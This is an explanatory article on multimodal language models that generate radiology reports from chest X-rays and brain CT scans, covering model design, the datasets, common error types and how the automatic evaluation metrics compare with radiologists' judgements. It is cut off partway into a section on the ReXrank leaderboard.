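# Radiology report generation by multimodal large language models: chest X-ray and 3D brain CT

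## What a radiology report contains and how a model writes one

Radiology report generation is the use of software to write a radiology report directly from the images, sometimes with the clinical question and earlier scans as further input. In most current work the software is a multimodal large language model, which is a language model like those behind chatbots that takes images as well as text. Most of these systems work on chest X-rays because there are large public collections of chest X-rays with their reports (Hartsock, Koutsoubis and colleagues, 2026, in *Clinical AI in Radiology*). There is less work on three-dimensional scans such as computed tomography (CT), which shows the body, or just the head, as a stack of cross-sections.

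### The report and its readers

An emergency or intensive care doctor is often the first to interpret a chest X-ray and act on it, and a radiologist reads it later and writes the report (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019, *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs*). Head CT works in much the same way. When a patient arrives with a suspected stroke, the treating team immediately looks for bleeding, which clot-dissolving drugs would make worse, and the radiologist's report then confirms or corrects that first reading. Some countries have hardly any radiologists to do the second reading; Rwanda had 11 for 12 million people in 2015.

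A short chest X-ray report, here for an imaginary patient, might run like this:

> Reason for exam: 71-year-old woman with fever and shortness of breath. Pneumonia?
>
> Comparison: chest X-ray from two days ago.
>
> Findings: Small left pleural effusion, new. Heart mildly enlarged, unchanged. No consolidation. No pneumothorax.
>
> Impression: New small left pleural effusion. No evidence of pneumonia.

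A pleural effusion is fluid between the lung and the chest wall. A pneumothorax is air that has leaked into the same space and may collapse the lung. Pneumonia usually appears on an X-ray as consolidation, which is lung tissue that has filled with fluid or pus.

The findings section lists what the images show, including relevant abnormalities that are absent. The impression gives the radiologist's conclusions, and a hurried doctor may read only that part. Here, the impression leaves out the enlarged heart because it has not changed, and "No consolidation" becomes "No evidence of pneumonia" because the question was whether the woman had pneumonia. If she had come to have the position of a feeding tube checked instead, her lungs would look the same, but the report would begin with the tube.

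A radiologist can call a finding "new" or "unchanged" only by comparing the current X-ray with an earlier one. Radiologists see the earlier images beside the current one, and they also have a short summary of the patient's condition and the reason for the exam.

*ICGF-CXRMate* (2026) suggests that a model benefits more from clinical text when it first selects the relevant parts. The paper scores clinical agreement with the radiologist's report out of 100. An earlier model, CXRMate-ED, scored 23.46 from images alone. Adding triage data, medicines, the indication and the patient's history made the prompt nearly 50% longer but barely raised the score, to 24.00. The new model first uses the image to select and condense the relevant parts of the same text, and it scored 28.86.

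### From pixels to sentences

Nearly all these systems use an image encoder, a connector and a language model in sequence. Microsoft Research's *LLaVA-Rad*, a 7-billion-parameter chest X-ray model published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, is a clear example.

The image encoder cuts the X-ray into small squares and produces a visual token for each, a vector of several hundred numbers that summarises the square and its surroundings. *Learning Entity-Informed Token Weights for Local Vision-Language Pretraining in Chest X-rays* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses X-rays of 518 × 518 pixels, which give 37 × 37 = 1,369 tokens if the squares are 14 pixels wide, a common choice. LLaVA-Rad's encoder, BiomedCLIP-CXR, was trained on pairs of X-rays and texts to bring each image's vector closer to the vector of its own report and move it away from those of other patients' reports. This training makes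 the encoder good at the distinctions that reports mention but doesn't push it to preserve those that reports leave out.

The connector is a small network of a few layers. It converts each visual token into a vector of the same length as the language model's word vectors.

The language model in LLaVA-Rad is Vicuna-7B, a general chat model. It receives a single sequence containing the converted visual tokens and the instruction "Describe the findings of the chest x-ray." Like other language models, it then computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the sequence, and repeats until it picks a stop marker. Microsoft Research's sample code always picks the most probable token.

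Some words in a generated report depend on the image, while others can be predicted from the preceding text. After "Small left pleural", for example, the next word is almost certain to be "effusion", even if the image is deleted. But "right" would have fit the sentence as well as "left", so the model needs the image to choose the correct side. A reader can't tell from the text alone which words depended on the image.

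The sample output that accompanies the code mixes specific findings with stock sentences. The X-ray has a pneumothorax, and the model reports a large one on the left, with a part at the top of the lung "measuring approximately 3.4 cm". The output ends with sentences found in thousands of reports, describing normal heart contours, clear lungs and no effusion. The model receives pixel values with no scale in centimetres, so the measurement can only be an estimate based on the usual size of a chest and the way radiologists usually phrase such findings.

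The training collection holds more than 697,000 pairs of images and texts from the United States, New Zealand, Brazil, Vietnam, Spain and China. Some of the texts are translations, and others are synthetic, generated for datasets that had no reports. The encoder learned from this collection, while the connector and the language model learned only from the reports of one Boston hospital. The model takes a day to train on eight A100 graphics processors, and Microsoft Research offers it for research, not clinical care.

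This last stage is visual instruction tuning, which means training on images that come with a written instruction and the desired answer, here the findings a radiologist wrote. The training objective is the negative log-likelihood of the report:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, X, q)$$

Here $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the radiologist's report, $X$ is the set of visual tokens, $q$ is the instruction, and $\theta$ is the set of parameters that training adjusts. At each position, the model receives the image and the radiologist's text so far, and assigns a probability to the radiologist's next token. If that probability is 0.9, the loss grows by 0.11; at 0.5 it grows by 0.69, and at 0.01 by 4.6. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps, over many thousands of reports, to reduce the total loss.

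This formula gives every token the same weight, so it penalizes a mistake on "left" no more than an equally bad guess at "the". During training, the model always predicts the next token from the radiologist's preceding text, but in use it predicts from its own, so a wrong word early in a report becomes part of the input for every later word.

### MIMIC-CXR

Most chest X-ray work uses MIMIC-CXR, a public dataset from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Johnson and colleagues released 377,110 images from 227,835 studies (a study is the image or images that share one report) of 65,379 patients, dating from 2011 to 2016. They identified every patient who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department in those years and collected all of that patient's chest X-rays from the period, so the set includes many images from outside emergency visits. About two thirds of the images come from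 standard front-and-side examinations and a third from portable machines. They removed only a few mislabelled images of other body parts, so the set includes images with badly positioned patients and cropped lungs. Anyone can get the data after taking a course on human-subjects research and signing a use agreement.

Software replaced names and other identifying details in the reports with underscores. It also shifted each patient's dates by a constant amount, which hides the real dates but preserves the order of the scans and the time between them. The release leaves out the clinical summary that the hospital's record system attached to each report, so the clinical question appears only if the radiologist repeated it in the text. Microsoft Research created *LLaVA-Rad MIMIC-CXR Annotations* (2025) because the usual rule-based programs for separating the reason for exam, the findings and the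 impression often fail.

*Recent Progress in Deep Learning for Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (2026), a review, lists other collections, including CheXpert Plus from Stanford, with 223,228 images, the much smaller IU X-ray set from Indiana, and PadChest from Spain, whose reports are in Spanish. But many X-rays come without full reports. Of the 592,580 used to train *CXR-LLaVA*, another model of the same design, only 217,699 had free-text reports. So many models have learned to write from the reports of radiologists at one American hospital. Microsoft Research warns that reporting styles differ between regions and health systems, and that anyone planning to use LLaVA-Rad on a new population should test it on that population.

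### Why the usual sentence wins

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often radiologists wrote each next word for images that look alike to the encoder. The probabilities therefore follow the image when the encoder clearly separates sick patients from healthy ones, but when a sign is faint they move towards what radiologists usually write, which for any particular disease is that it is absent.

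Suppose the encoder maps 100 X-rays to the same vectors, and 35 of them show a small effusion. A perfectly trained model gives "no effusion" a probability of 65% on every one. If it always picks the most probable wording, it writes "No pleural effusion" 100 times and misses all 35 effusions. If it samples from the probabilities instead, it misses about 23 of the 35 and reports an effusion in about 23 of the 65 patients without one. Further training on the same vectors would not help, because the model is already optimal under its training objective.

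According to *Recalibration of deep learning models for abnormality detection in smartphone-captured chest radiograph*, 33.3% of 248,263 frontal training images in MIMIC-CXR are labeled "no finding", so most show something. But an enlarged heart appears in only 19.7% of the images and a lung lesion in 2.8%, so for any single disease, "no" is nearly always the more likely answer.

Removing the image is a crude test for this habit. Liu and colleagues gave five models a blank picture instead of an X-ray, and in the case they show, all five wrote a report with no abnormal findings. None had been trained to reject invalid images. Liu and colleagues also compared scores with and without the image over 2,347 studies, using a composite measure of report quality. Without the image, their own model's score fell by 0.434 points, while the others' fell by between 0.019 and 0.235. A model whose score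 fell by only 0.019 was getting very little from the X-ray.

Something similar happens in question answering. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked eight systems yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, then swapped each X-ray for one with the opposite answer. One multimodal model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered yes to every question. Even the four systems that used the image repeated about half of their originally correct answers after the swap, when those answers were wrong. This is supporting evidence at most, because the question already names the disease, which makes an answer easier to fake than a report.

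### A CT scan as input

A chest X-ray is a flat shadow image in which the heart, ribs and lungs overlap. A CT scanner takes X-ray measurements from many angles and computes the density at each point, which gives a stack of slices. A head CT has perhaps 30 slices at 5 mm thickness, or 160 at 1 mm, each typically 512 × 512 points.

The values have a fixed physical meaning. On the Hounsfield scale water is 0 and air is −1,000. Brain tissue lies roughly between 20 and 45, fresh blood around 60 to 80, and dense bone above 1,000. A screen with 256 shades of grey that tried to show the full range of some 4,000 units would spend one shade on every 16, and grey and white matter, which differ by about 10, would merge. So radiologists look through display windows. A window has a centre $c$ and a width $w$, and it maps a density $h$ to a shade

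$$g(h) = 255 \cdot \min\left(1, \max\left(0, \frac{h - (c - w/2)}{w}\right)\right)$$

so that everything below the window is black and everything above it white. Typical settings for the head, which vary between hospitals, are these:

| Window | Centre | Width | Densities shown | What it brings out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 40 | 80 | 0 to 80 | Grey against white matter, early stroke |
| Blood (subdural) | 80 | 200 | −20 to 180 | Thin layers of blood next to the skull |
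| Bone | 600 | 2,800 | −800 to 2,000 | Fractures |

The blood window exists because fresh blood and bone both look nearly white in the brain window, where a thin bleed along the inside of the skull can blend into the bone. If a model receives only the brain window, such a bleed can be lost before the image reaches the encoder.

Then there is sheer quantity. Treat each slice as if it were a chest X-ray, at 1,369 visual tokens, and 30 slices come to 41,070 tokens and 160 slices to 219,040. Feeding the three windows as separate pictures triples both. Vicuna-7B, LLaVA-Rad's language model, accepts a sequence of about 4,000 tokens in its standard version. (One trick spares the tripling: encoders made for photographs expect a red, a green and a blue channel, and a developer can put one window in each.)

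The usual solution is to make each token cover more of the scan. If the encoder works on blocks of 16 × 16 × 16 points instead of flat squares, a thin-slice scan yields 32 × 32 × 10 = 10,240 tokens, still seven times as many as the X-ray. Each token then represents 4,096 density values. A bleed 5 mm across fills about 320 of these, or 8% of a block if it falls entirely within one.

CT gives the encoder fainter signals and, at least in public, fewer reports to learn from, so one would expect models to fall back on stock sentences especially often. Good evidence supports this for chest CT. In *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?*, Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues (2026) ran four published models on CT-RATE, a public set of 25,678 chest CT studies. One model, CT-CHAT, gave the identical normal report for 452 of 1,564 scans (28.9%), while the radiologists' most repeated report covered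 0.8%. Fluid around the heart was present in 112 scans, and two of the four models never mentioned it. Word-for-word repetition is only part of the problem, since two of the models rarely repeated a report but still missed most findings.

In the most telling experiment, a simple classifier reading the encoder's vectors improved from 0.385 to 0.512 on F1 as the encoder got better. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of findings caught with the share of claimed findings that are correct. A LLaVA-type report generator using the same three encoders stayed between 0.184 and 0.193, so it was failing to use information that was in the vectors. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues suspect the next-token training objective is the cause. In their method, a classifier with extra weight on rare findings decides which findings are present, and a language model, with no further training, writes the report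 using similar reports as a guide. This method caught 65% of findings, compared with 16% for CT-CHAT. It also reported 5.25 abnormal findings per report, against 3.43 in the radiologists' reports, so it omits fewer findings but invents some.

### The kinds of error

Go back to the woman with the small left effusion. A model's draft of her report can go wrong in these ways:

- An invented finding, which papers often call a hallucination: "Small right pneumothorax."
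- An omission: the draft lists the heart and the absence of pneumonia, and there is no effusion in it.
- A laterality error, the wrong side of the body: "Small right pleural effusion."
- The wrong severity: "Large left pleural effusion."
- A reference to an earlier scan the model never received: "Left effusion, unchanged."

Invented findings, omissions and wrong sides do different kinds of harm. A doctor who reads about an invented pneumothorax in the draft can check the image and not find it, but nothing in the draft prompts the doctor to look for an omitted finding. Naming the wrong side is an error of one token, but it could lead a doctor draining fluid to insert the needle on the wrong side.

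Real drafts also have these faults in milder forms. In a case from Liu and colleagues, the radiologist had described a borderline enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs. Several models called the enlargement mild, one wrote "stable" with nothing in the reference report to support it, and three left out at least one relevant finding. Two radiologists might well disagree about whether the enlargement was borderline or mild, but the missing findings are harder to excuse. *Recent Progress in Deep Learning for Chest X-Ray Report Generation* reports that experts found 72% factual accuracy in recent work, with poorer results on rare diseases and side views, since most systems train mainly on frontal images.

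Models write "unchanged" without an earlier image to compare because radiologists compare images all the time, so the training reports are full of words like "stable" and "new". A model that only ever receives single images learns to write those words too. Developers can supply the earlier X-ray, as Liu and colleagues do whenever there is one, or they can remove comparisons from the training reports. *RadVLM* (2025) used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove mentions of earlier studies because the system was to work on one image at a time. This removes true comparisons along with the false ones. The woman's report would then say that she has a small left effusion, but her doctor would have to find out elsewhere that it was not there two days ago.

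## How the quality of a generated report is measured

A test set for report generation may contain thousands of X-rays, too many for radiologists to check every draft against its image. Researchers therefore score most drafts automatically by comparing each one with its reference report, which a radiologist wrote for the same X-ray. The automatic measures fall into four groups: word overlap, agreement on labels or entities, composite scores fitted to radiologists' error counts, and grading by a language model.

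A small example shows how differently they behave. Suppose the reference report reads "Small left pleural effusion, no pneumothorax", and three systems have each written a draft:

- The wrong-side draft: "Small right pleural effusion, no pneumothorax."
- The paraphrase: "Small amount of fluid in the left pleural space. Pneumothorax is absent."
- The stock draft: "No pleural effusion, no pneumothorax."

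Only the paraphrase is correct. The wrong-side draft has a laterality error, and the stock draft omits the one abnormality.

### Word overlap

BLEU comes from machine translation. It is the share of the draft's words, or runs of words, that also occur in the reference:

$$\text{BLEU-}N = \min\left(1, e^{1 - r/c}\right) \cdot \left(\prod_{n=1}^{N} p_n\right)^{1/N}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the draft's $n$-word sequences that also appear in the reference, $c$ is the draft's length and $r$ is the reference's length. The first factor lowers the score of drafts shorter than the reference. A repeated word counts only as many times as it occurs in the reference.

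BLEU-1 measures the share of a draft's words that appear in the reference, with a penalty for drafts shorter than the reference. The wrong-side draft matches on five of its six words and scores 5/6 = 0.83. The stock draft matches on four of five, but the length penalty lowers its score from 0.80 to 0.65. The paraphrase is the only correct draft, but it scores lowest, at 4/12 = 0.33, because only "small", "left", "pleural" and "pneumothorax" match among its twelve words. BLEU-2 also counts pairs of words, which widens the gap between the wrong-side draft (0.71) and the paraphrase (0.17).

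ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has length $\ell$, then

$$P = \frac{\ell}{c}, \qquad R = \frac{\ell}{r}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The wrong-side draft scores 0.83, the stock draft 0.73 and the paraphrase 0.44, which is the same order as before.

BERTScore measures similarity between word vectors from a language model instead of counting exact matches, so "fluid" can partly match "effusion". But "left" and "right" occur in almost identical contexts and have similar vectors, so naming the wrong side still lowers the score only slightly.

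### Labels and entities

A second family first extracts the medical content of both reports and then compares that. CheXbert is a language model that reads a report and marks each of 14 categories (13 common findings, such as pleural effusion and an enlarged heart, plus "no finding") as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned. Researchers run it on the draft and on the reference and compute

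$$F1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ counts findings positive in both reports, $FP$ those positive only in the draft, and $FN$ those positive only in the reference. The paraphrase now gets full marks and the stock draft gets zero. But the wrong-side draft also gets full marks, because CheXbert has no label for the side. It has none for size either, or for anything outside its 14 categories.

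Two papers that both report "CheXbert F1" may have calculated it differently. According to the review *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, some papers use all 14 categories and others only five. Some average the scores for each finding (macro), while others pool the counts across findings first (micro), which lets common findings dominate the score. The labeller can also fail on unfamiliar reports. The developers of Janus-Pro-CXR, a chest X-ray model, found that CheXbert's performance varied on their own test data and built a second labeller (*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*).

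RadGraph F1 has no fixed list of findings. RadGraph is a model trained on reports that experts annotated, and it turns a report into a graph. The nodes are entities, either parts of the body or observations, and each observation carries a mark for present, uncertain or absent. The edges are relations, such as "effusion is located at pleural". Two entities match if the word and the type agree, and two relations match if their type and both ends agree. The score is the average of two F1 values:

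$$\text{RadGraph F1} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(F1_{\text{entities}} + F1_{\text{relations}}\right)$$

The reference in the example has five entities and three relations. The wrong-side draft matches four entities and two relations, so it scores (0.80 + 0.67)/2 = 0.73. On a plausible parse, the paraphrase has seven entities, four of which match. None of its relations match, because they involve "fluid" and "space" where the reference has "effusion" and "pleural", so it scores about 0.33. The stock draft scores 0.25. RadGraph F1 therefore gives the omission a low score but still ranks the wrong-side draft far above the correct paraphrase.

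Developers have filled some of these gaps. RaTEScore allows for synonyms and gives more weight to diagnostically important entities. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) adds a version of RadGraph F1 that compares only the part of the graph concerned with left and right. *A Review of Longitudinal Radiology Report Generation* (2025) finds that the usual measures also largely ignore change over time, although "new" or "unchanged" may be the most important word in a report. Temporal Entity F1, a newer measure, compares only words of this kind.

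### A composite fitted to error counts

RadCliQ starts from what radiologists do when they check a report, which is to count its mistakes. Its developers had six radiologists count the errors in 200 candidate reports and then fitted a linear regression to predict the count from existing scores. The first version used two of them:

$$\text{predicted errors} = 1.642 - 0.559\, z_{\text{BLEU}} - 0.526\, z_{\text{RadGraph}}$$

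Each $z$ is the number of standard deviations a score is above or below the average. A report with average scores on both metrics has a predicted 1.64 errors, and a report one standard deviation better on both has a predicted 0.56. Later versions add BERTScore and a CheXbert similarity. Lower values are better, so some leaderboards report the reciprocal.

A composite metric can only reweight the metrics it combines. The wrong-side draft scores higher than the paraphrase on both BLEU and RadGraph F1, so this formula predicts fewer errors for it whenever both coefficients are negative. The formula also gives a single number and doesn't list the mistakes.

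### Language models as graders

GREEN is a model judge, that is, a language model that reads both reports and lists the differences. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, had GPT-4 annotate 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the annotations, so that hospitals could run it without sending reports to an outside company. The judge sorts clinically significant errors into six types: an invented finding, an omission, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison that the reference does not make, and a missing comparison. It also counts the findings on which the two reports agree. Then

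$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \text{significant errors}}$$

and the score is 0 if nothing matches.

The paraphrase agrees with the reference on the effusion and on the absence of a pneumothorax, so it scores 2/(2 + 0) = 1. The wrong-side draft agrees on the pneumothorax and has one location error, so it scores 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. (A judge that counted the effusion as both matched and misplaced would give 2/3.) GREEN is the first measure here that gives the correct draft the top score and the wrong-side draft a lower one.

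RadFact, which came with Microsoft's chest X-ray model in *MAIRA-2* (2024), works sentence by sentence. A language model decides whether the reference supports each statement in the draft, and whether the draft supports each statement in the reference:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{draft statements the reference supports}}{\text{all draft statements}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{reference statements the draft supports}}{\text{all reference statements}}$$

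Invented findings lower the precision and omissions lower the recall, so RadFact separates two faults that GREEN adds together. The scores for the three drafts, worked out by hand, are:

| Measure | Wrong side | Correct paraphrase | Stock normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| CheXbert F1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.73 | about 0.33 | 0.25 |
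| GREEN | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| RadFact, precision and recall | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

GREEN gives the wrong-side draft and the stock draft the same score. A more general weakness of its formula is that normal findings count as matches. If the reference and the wrong-side draft both also mentioned a normal heart, clear lungs and intact ribs, the draft would score 4/5 = 0.8 despite the same dangerous mistake. Longer drafts can contain more matches, so when a draft is longer than the reference, a variant called LC-GREEN divides the score by the ratio of their lengths.

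*CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) changes the formula by having the judge ignore normal findings and weight each abnormal one by urgency: 1 for a finding such as a tension pneumothorax, 0.5 for one that changes treatment without being an emergency, 0.25 for one with minimal clinical impact and 0 for harmless changes expected at the patient's age. A draft that reports nothing abnormal scores 0 when the reference has an abnormality, because it is no more useful to a radiologist than a blank normal template. A negative score means the draft has more weighted errors than correct findings and would probably take longer to fix than the template. With a weight of 0.5 for the effusion, the stock draft scores 0 and the wrong-side draft 0.5.

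The CRIMSON team also wrote 30 short test cases on which three chest radiologists had agreed about the right ranking. BLEU, ROUGE-L, CheXbert, RadGraph and RadCliQ failed all three cases about location, and GREEN passed all three. GREEN passed only one of the three paraphrase cases, so it may not always give the perfect score shown in the table above. CRIMSON passed all 30 cases, but the same team designed the measure and the test.

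Almost all of these measures were built for chest X-rays. The brain scan systems BrainGPT and Neuro-VL come with their own, FORTE and NeuroJudge.

### How closely the measures follow radiologists

To test a measure, researchers ask radiologists to judge a set of reports and check whether the measure puts them in the same order. The usual statistic is Kendall's tau. Of all possible pairs of reports, let $C$ be the number that the measure and the radiologists rank the same way and $D$ the number they rank in opposite ways. Leaving ties aside,

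$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

A tau of 0 is no better than tossing a coin, and a tau of 0.6 means the same order for 80% of pairs.

Most of the published evidence comes from one dataset, ReXVal, which contains the error counts used to build RadCliQ. It covers 50 studies from MIMIC-CXR, each with four candidate reports. The candidates are radiologists' reports on other patients, not model-generated reports, and each was chosen because it scored highest against the reference on one measure. Six radiologists counted the discrepancies between the text of each candidate and the text of the reference.

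The table below gives tau for three tests, with signs set so that positive values mean agreement with the radiologists. Ostmeier and colleagues used all the errors in ReXVal. Baharoon and colleagues used only the significant errors and reported the four groups of candidates separately, so their results appear as ranges. For *RadEval*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected a new set of 208 studies with three candidate reports each and also used significant errors.

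| Measure | ReXVal, all errors (Ostmeier and colleagues) | ReXVal, significant errors (Baharoon and colleagues) | New set (Xu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.35 | 0.13 to 0.52 | −0.03 |
| ROUGE | 0.56 | 0.54 to 0.67 | 0.04 |
| CheXbert | not given | 0.18 to 0.46 | −0.07 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 | 0.41 to 0.64 | 0.01 |
| RadCliQ | 0.61 | 0.12 to 0.35 | 0.11 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.62 to 0.70 | 0.18 |

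GREEN is the best or nearly the best of these six measures in every column, but the correlations in the last column are weak. On the new set, BLEU, ROUGE and RadGraph F1 show no significant relation to the radiologists' error counts, and CheXbert correlates slightly in the wrong direction. GREEN's 0.18 means that it ranks about 59% of pairs of reports in the same order as the radiologists. Part of the reason is that this test pools reports on different patients, and a complicated X-ray offers more chances for error than a simple one. When Xu and colleagues compared only reports on the same imaging study, BLEU rose to 0.15, but GREEN rose only to 0.20.

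RadCliQ has two very different scores on the same data. Its developers fitted it to part of ReXVal, so *FineRadScore* (2024) compares its own metric with RadCliQ on only the 40 pairs they had held back. That metric, another model judge, counts the lines a radiologist would have to correct and rates the severity of each. It did about as well as RadCliQ on those pairs. The 0.61 comes from all 200 pairs, including those used to fit RadCliQ. The software may matter too, since Xu and colleagues point out that composite scores like this one are hard to reproduce.

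Stronger model judges do better, but only to a limited extent. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini with GREEN's instructions on the findings sections from Xu and colleagues' set. GREEN reached a tau of 0.33, and RadFact with the same model reached 0.30. On RaTE-Eval, a set covering nine types of imaging in which experts gave each report an overall mark from 0 to 5, GREEN reached 0.42 and RadFact 0.31. CRIMSON had reached 0.61 to 0.71 on ReXVal with GPT-5.2 as its judge, but with GPT-4.1 mini it reached only 0.26 and 0.22 on these two sets, and two other judges did little better. Results on ReXVal evidently don't carry over well to other sets.

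A metric's agreement with radiologists also depends on how they record their judgement. When Bologna and colleagues replaced the GREEN formula with a plain count of the errors the judge had found, tau rose from 0.33 to 0.56 on the set where radiologists counted errors. On RaTE-Eval, where radiologists gave overall marks, the same change cut tau from 0.42 to 0.20. Part of any correlation therefore comes from the metric and the radiologists using the same kind of scale. A model trained on RaTE-Eval marks reached 0.58 on that set, the best result in the study, but 0.19 on the error-count set.

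The judges are also worse at counting omissions than invented findings. Bologna and colleagues had GPT-4.1 insert one, two or three errors into each reference report. The judges found most of the invented findings but undercounted the missing ones when there was more than one. With GREEN's instructions, the judges' counts had a correlation with the true number of 0.91 for invented findings and 0.75 for missing ones. This is a problem because, as the previous section showed, omissions are the errors a doctor is least likely to notice from the draft.

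There is less evidence for CT, but it supports the same conclusion. In *How Well Do Multi-modal LLMs Interpret CT Scans?* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 graded model descriptions of single abnormalities on body part, location and type. Its grades correlated strongly with human grades, while BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR (another word-overlap measure) correlated weakly. The human graders were three bioinformatics PhDs, not radiologists, who discussed the grading with a clinician. In Bologna and colleagues' data, the correlation for CT reports was 0.56 over 62 pairs, higher than for any other type of scan.

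Other recent tests fall in the same range. *ReportQA* (2026), which grades a report by asking questions about it, reached 0.39 on 100 pairs from another public set and beat both GREEN and RaTEScore. Figures from other parts of medicine can look better. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a panel of three models that reached 0.90 on questions about lung cancer care. But that panel used a fixed marking scheme, and studies in the review use at least nine different agreement statistics, so the 0.90 can't be compared with a tau.

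These measures are so loosely tied to quality that the choice of measure can decide which model wins. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) compares models on a large American test set. One version of the CheXOne model leads on RadGraph F1, RadCliQ, BLEU and ROUGE-L, and another version leads on CheXbert. Harrison.ai's own model leads on a method the company devised, in which a model judge scores findings and diagnoses. The company argues that this score is closer to clinical correctness, which may be true, but concedes that no automatic evaluator fully captures the quality of a report.

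### What radiologists measure

Radiologists can judge reports directly, and studies ask them to do it in several ways.

Error counts are the most detailed measure. In ReXVal, each radiologist sorted errors into the six types that GREEN later adopted and marked each one as significant or not. Other studies grade severity line by line. *Vision-Language Models for Medical Report Generation and Visual Question Answering* (2024) describes summarizing these grades by the worst line in the report or by the average over all lines. The average can hide a single fatal mistake among ten harmless lines, and the worst grade is the same for a report with one serious error as for a report with five. Radiologists also disagree about error counts. In ReXVal, two radiologists counting significant errors in the same report differed by 0.83 on average, and the two who agreed least differed by 1.37.

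Acceptability is quicker to judge. Three radiologists rated reports from CXR-LLaVA on a four-point scale: acceptable, acceptable after minor revision, acceptable after major revision, or unacceptable. They placed 72.7% in the top two grades. This is probably the source of the 72% "factual accuracy" that *Recent Progress in Deep Learning for Chest X-Ray Report Generation* gives for recent work. If so, the label overstates the result, because a report that needs minor revision has something wrong with it. The ratings also depend on how carefully the reader checks the image, since a report with a plausible omission will seem acceptable to anyone who does not look for what is missing.

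In a blinded preference test, readers see two reports without knowing who or what wrote them and pick the better one. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* describes a typical design, in which physicians compared a generated report with the radiologist's own for each X-ray, in random order, on criteria that included completeness, correctness and clinical utility. Because the readers have the image, they can judge the reference report too, and may prefer the generated one. But a preference is only relative, so readers can prefer an unsafe draft to a poor report. Blinding can also fail if readers recognize the model's style.

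Ostmeier and colleagues tested GREEN against the preferences of two radiologists, one with more than 5 years' experience and the other with more than 25. The radiologists compared two machine-written reports for each of 100 X-rays. Where they agreed on the better report, GREEN matched their choice 62% of the time (confidence interval 49% to 75%, which includes the 50% expected by chance). GPT-4 matched their choice only 23% of the time when asked directly which report was better, but 68% of the time when it supplied the error counts and the GREEN formula computed the score.

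Editing time and reading time are the measures closest to what a hospital would pay for. Researchers record how long a radiologist takes to finish a report from a draft and compare it with the time taken to write one from scratch. But a radiologist who trusts the draft and skims the image will also be fast, so a time saving means little unless somebody also checks the finished reports for errors.

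### The reference report as a standard

The reference report is one radiologist's opinion, written during a working day for a particular doctor, but every automatic measure described above treats it as the truth. The disagreement in ReXVal shows how far a second radiologist's opinion could differ.

The reference report is sometimes wrong. Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026), in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, point out that a report can be internally consistent and still miss an abnormality or include one that isn't there. Comparing texts cannot reveal such an error. If the radiologist overlooked a small effusion and the model reported it, GREEN counts the effusion as an invented finding and RadFact gives the model a lower precision score.

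More often, the reference report is incomplete on purpose. Radiologists leave out findings that do not matter for the patient, such as calcium in the aorta of a 75-year-old, and they differ in how much they leave out. A model that correctly mentions the calcium loses marks for it. For this reason, Baharoon and colleagues give such findings a weight of zero. They also exclude normal findings, because which ones a radiologist lists is largely a matter of style.

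References also contain information that is not in the image, such as comparisons with an earlier scan, diagnoses the radiologist knew from the patient's history, and records of phone calls to the ward. One sample of GREEN's output lists as an error that the candidate report mentions a discussion between doctors that the reference does not. If the reference had mentioned the discussion instead, a model that had learned to invent such discussions might have matched it better than one that described only the X-ray.

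Researchers have good reason to use these references, because no others exist in quantity. MIMIC-CXR and the other large collections hold hundreds of thousands of reports, which hospitals produced at no extra cost to research. The sets that several radiologists read together are much smaller. In VinDr-CXR, from Vietnam, five radiologists agreed on the labels for 3,000 test images, and the CheXpert test set, from Stanford, has 500 studies with expert labels. Both sets contain labels rather than full reports, so a test on them cannot show whether a model describes an effusion as small or large unless the labels include size. Errors in the references also leave the ranking of models mostly unchanged if they are random, because they lower every model's score by about the same amount, though they make the absolute scores inaccurate.

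This defence is weak because it assumes that errors fall at random. A model trained on one hospital's reports learns that hospital's habits, including what its radiologists tend to leave out. This raises its score on test reports from the same hospital without making it better at reading X-rays. A system that read X-rays better than the radiologists who wrote the references would also lose points wherever it was right and they were wrong. Readers could not tell from its score alone whether it was correcting the references or making things up, so someone would have to check the images.

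## ReXrank: chest X-ray models compared on public test sets

Until 2024, developers of chest X-ray models mostly chose their own test sets and metrics, so their published results were hard to compare. ReXrank is a public leaderboard that evaluates every model on the same test sets with the same metrics. Pranav Rajpurkar's laboratory at Harvard Medical School launched it in 2024, and any developer can submit a model.

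### Four test sets and one ranking

*ReXrank* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) combines three public test sets with a private one, ReXGradient, which the company Gradient Health supplied.

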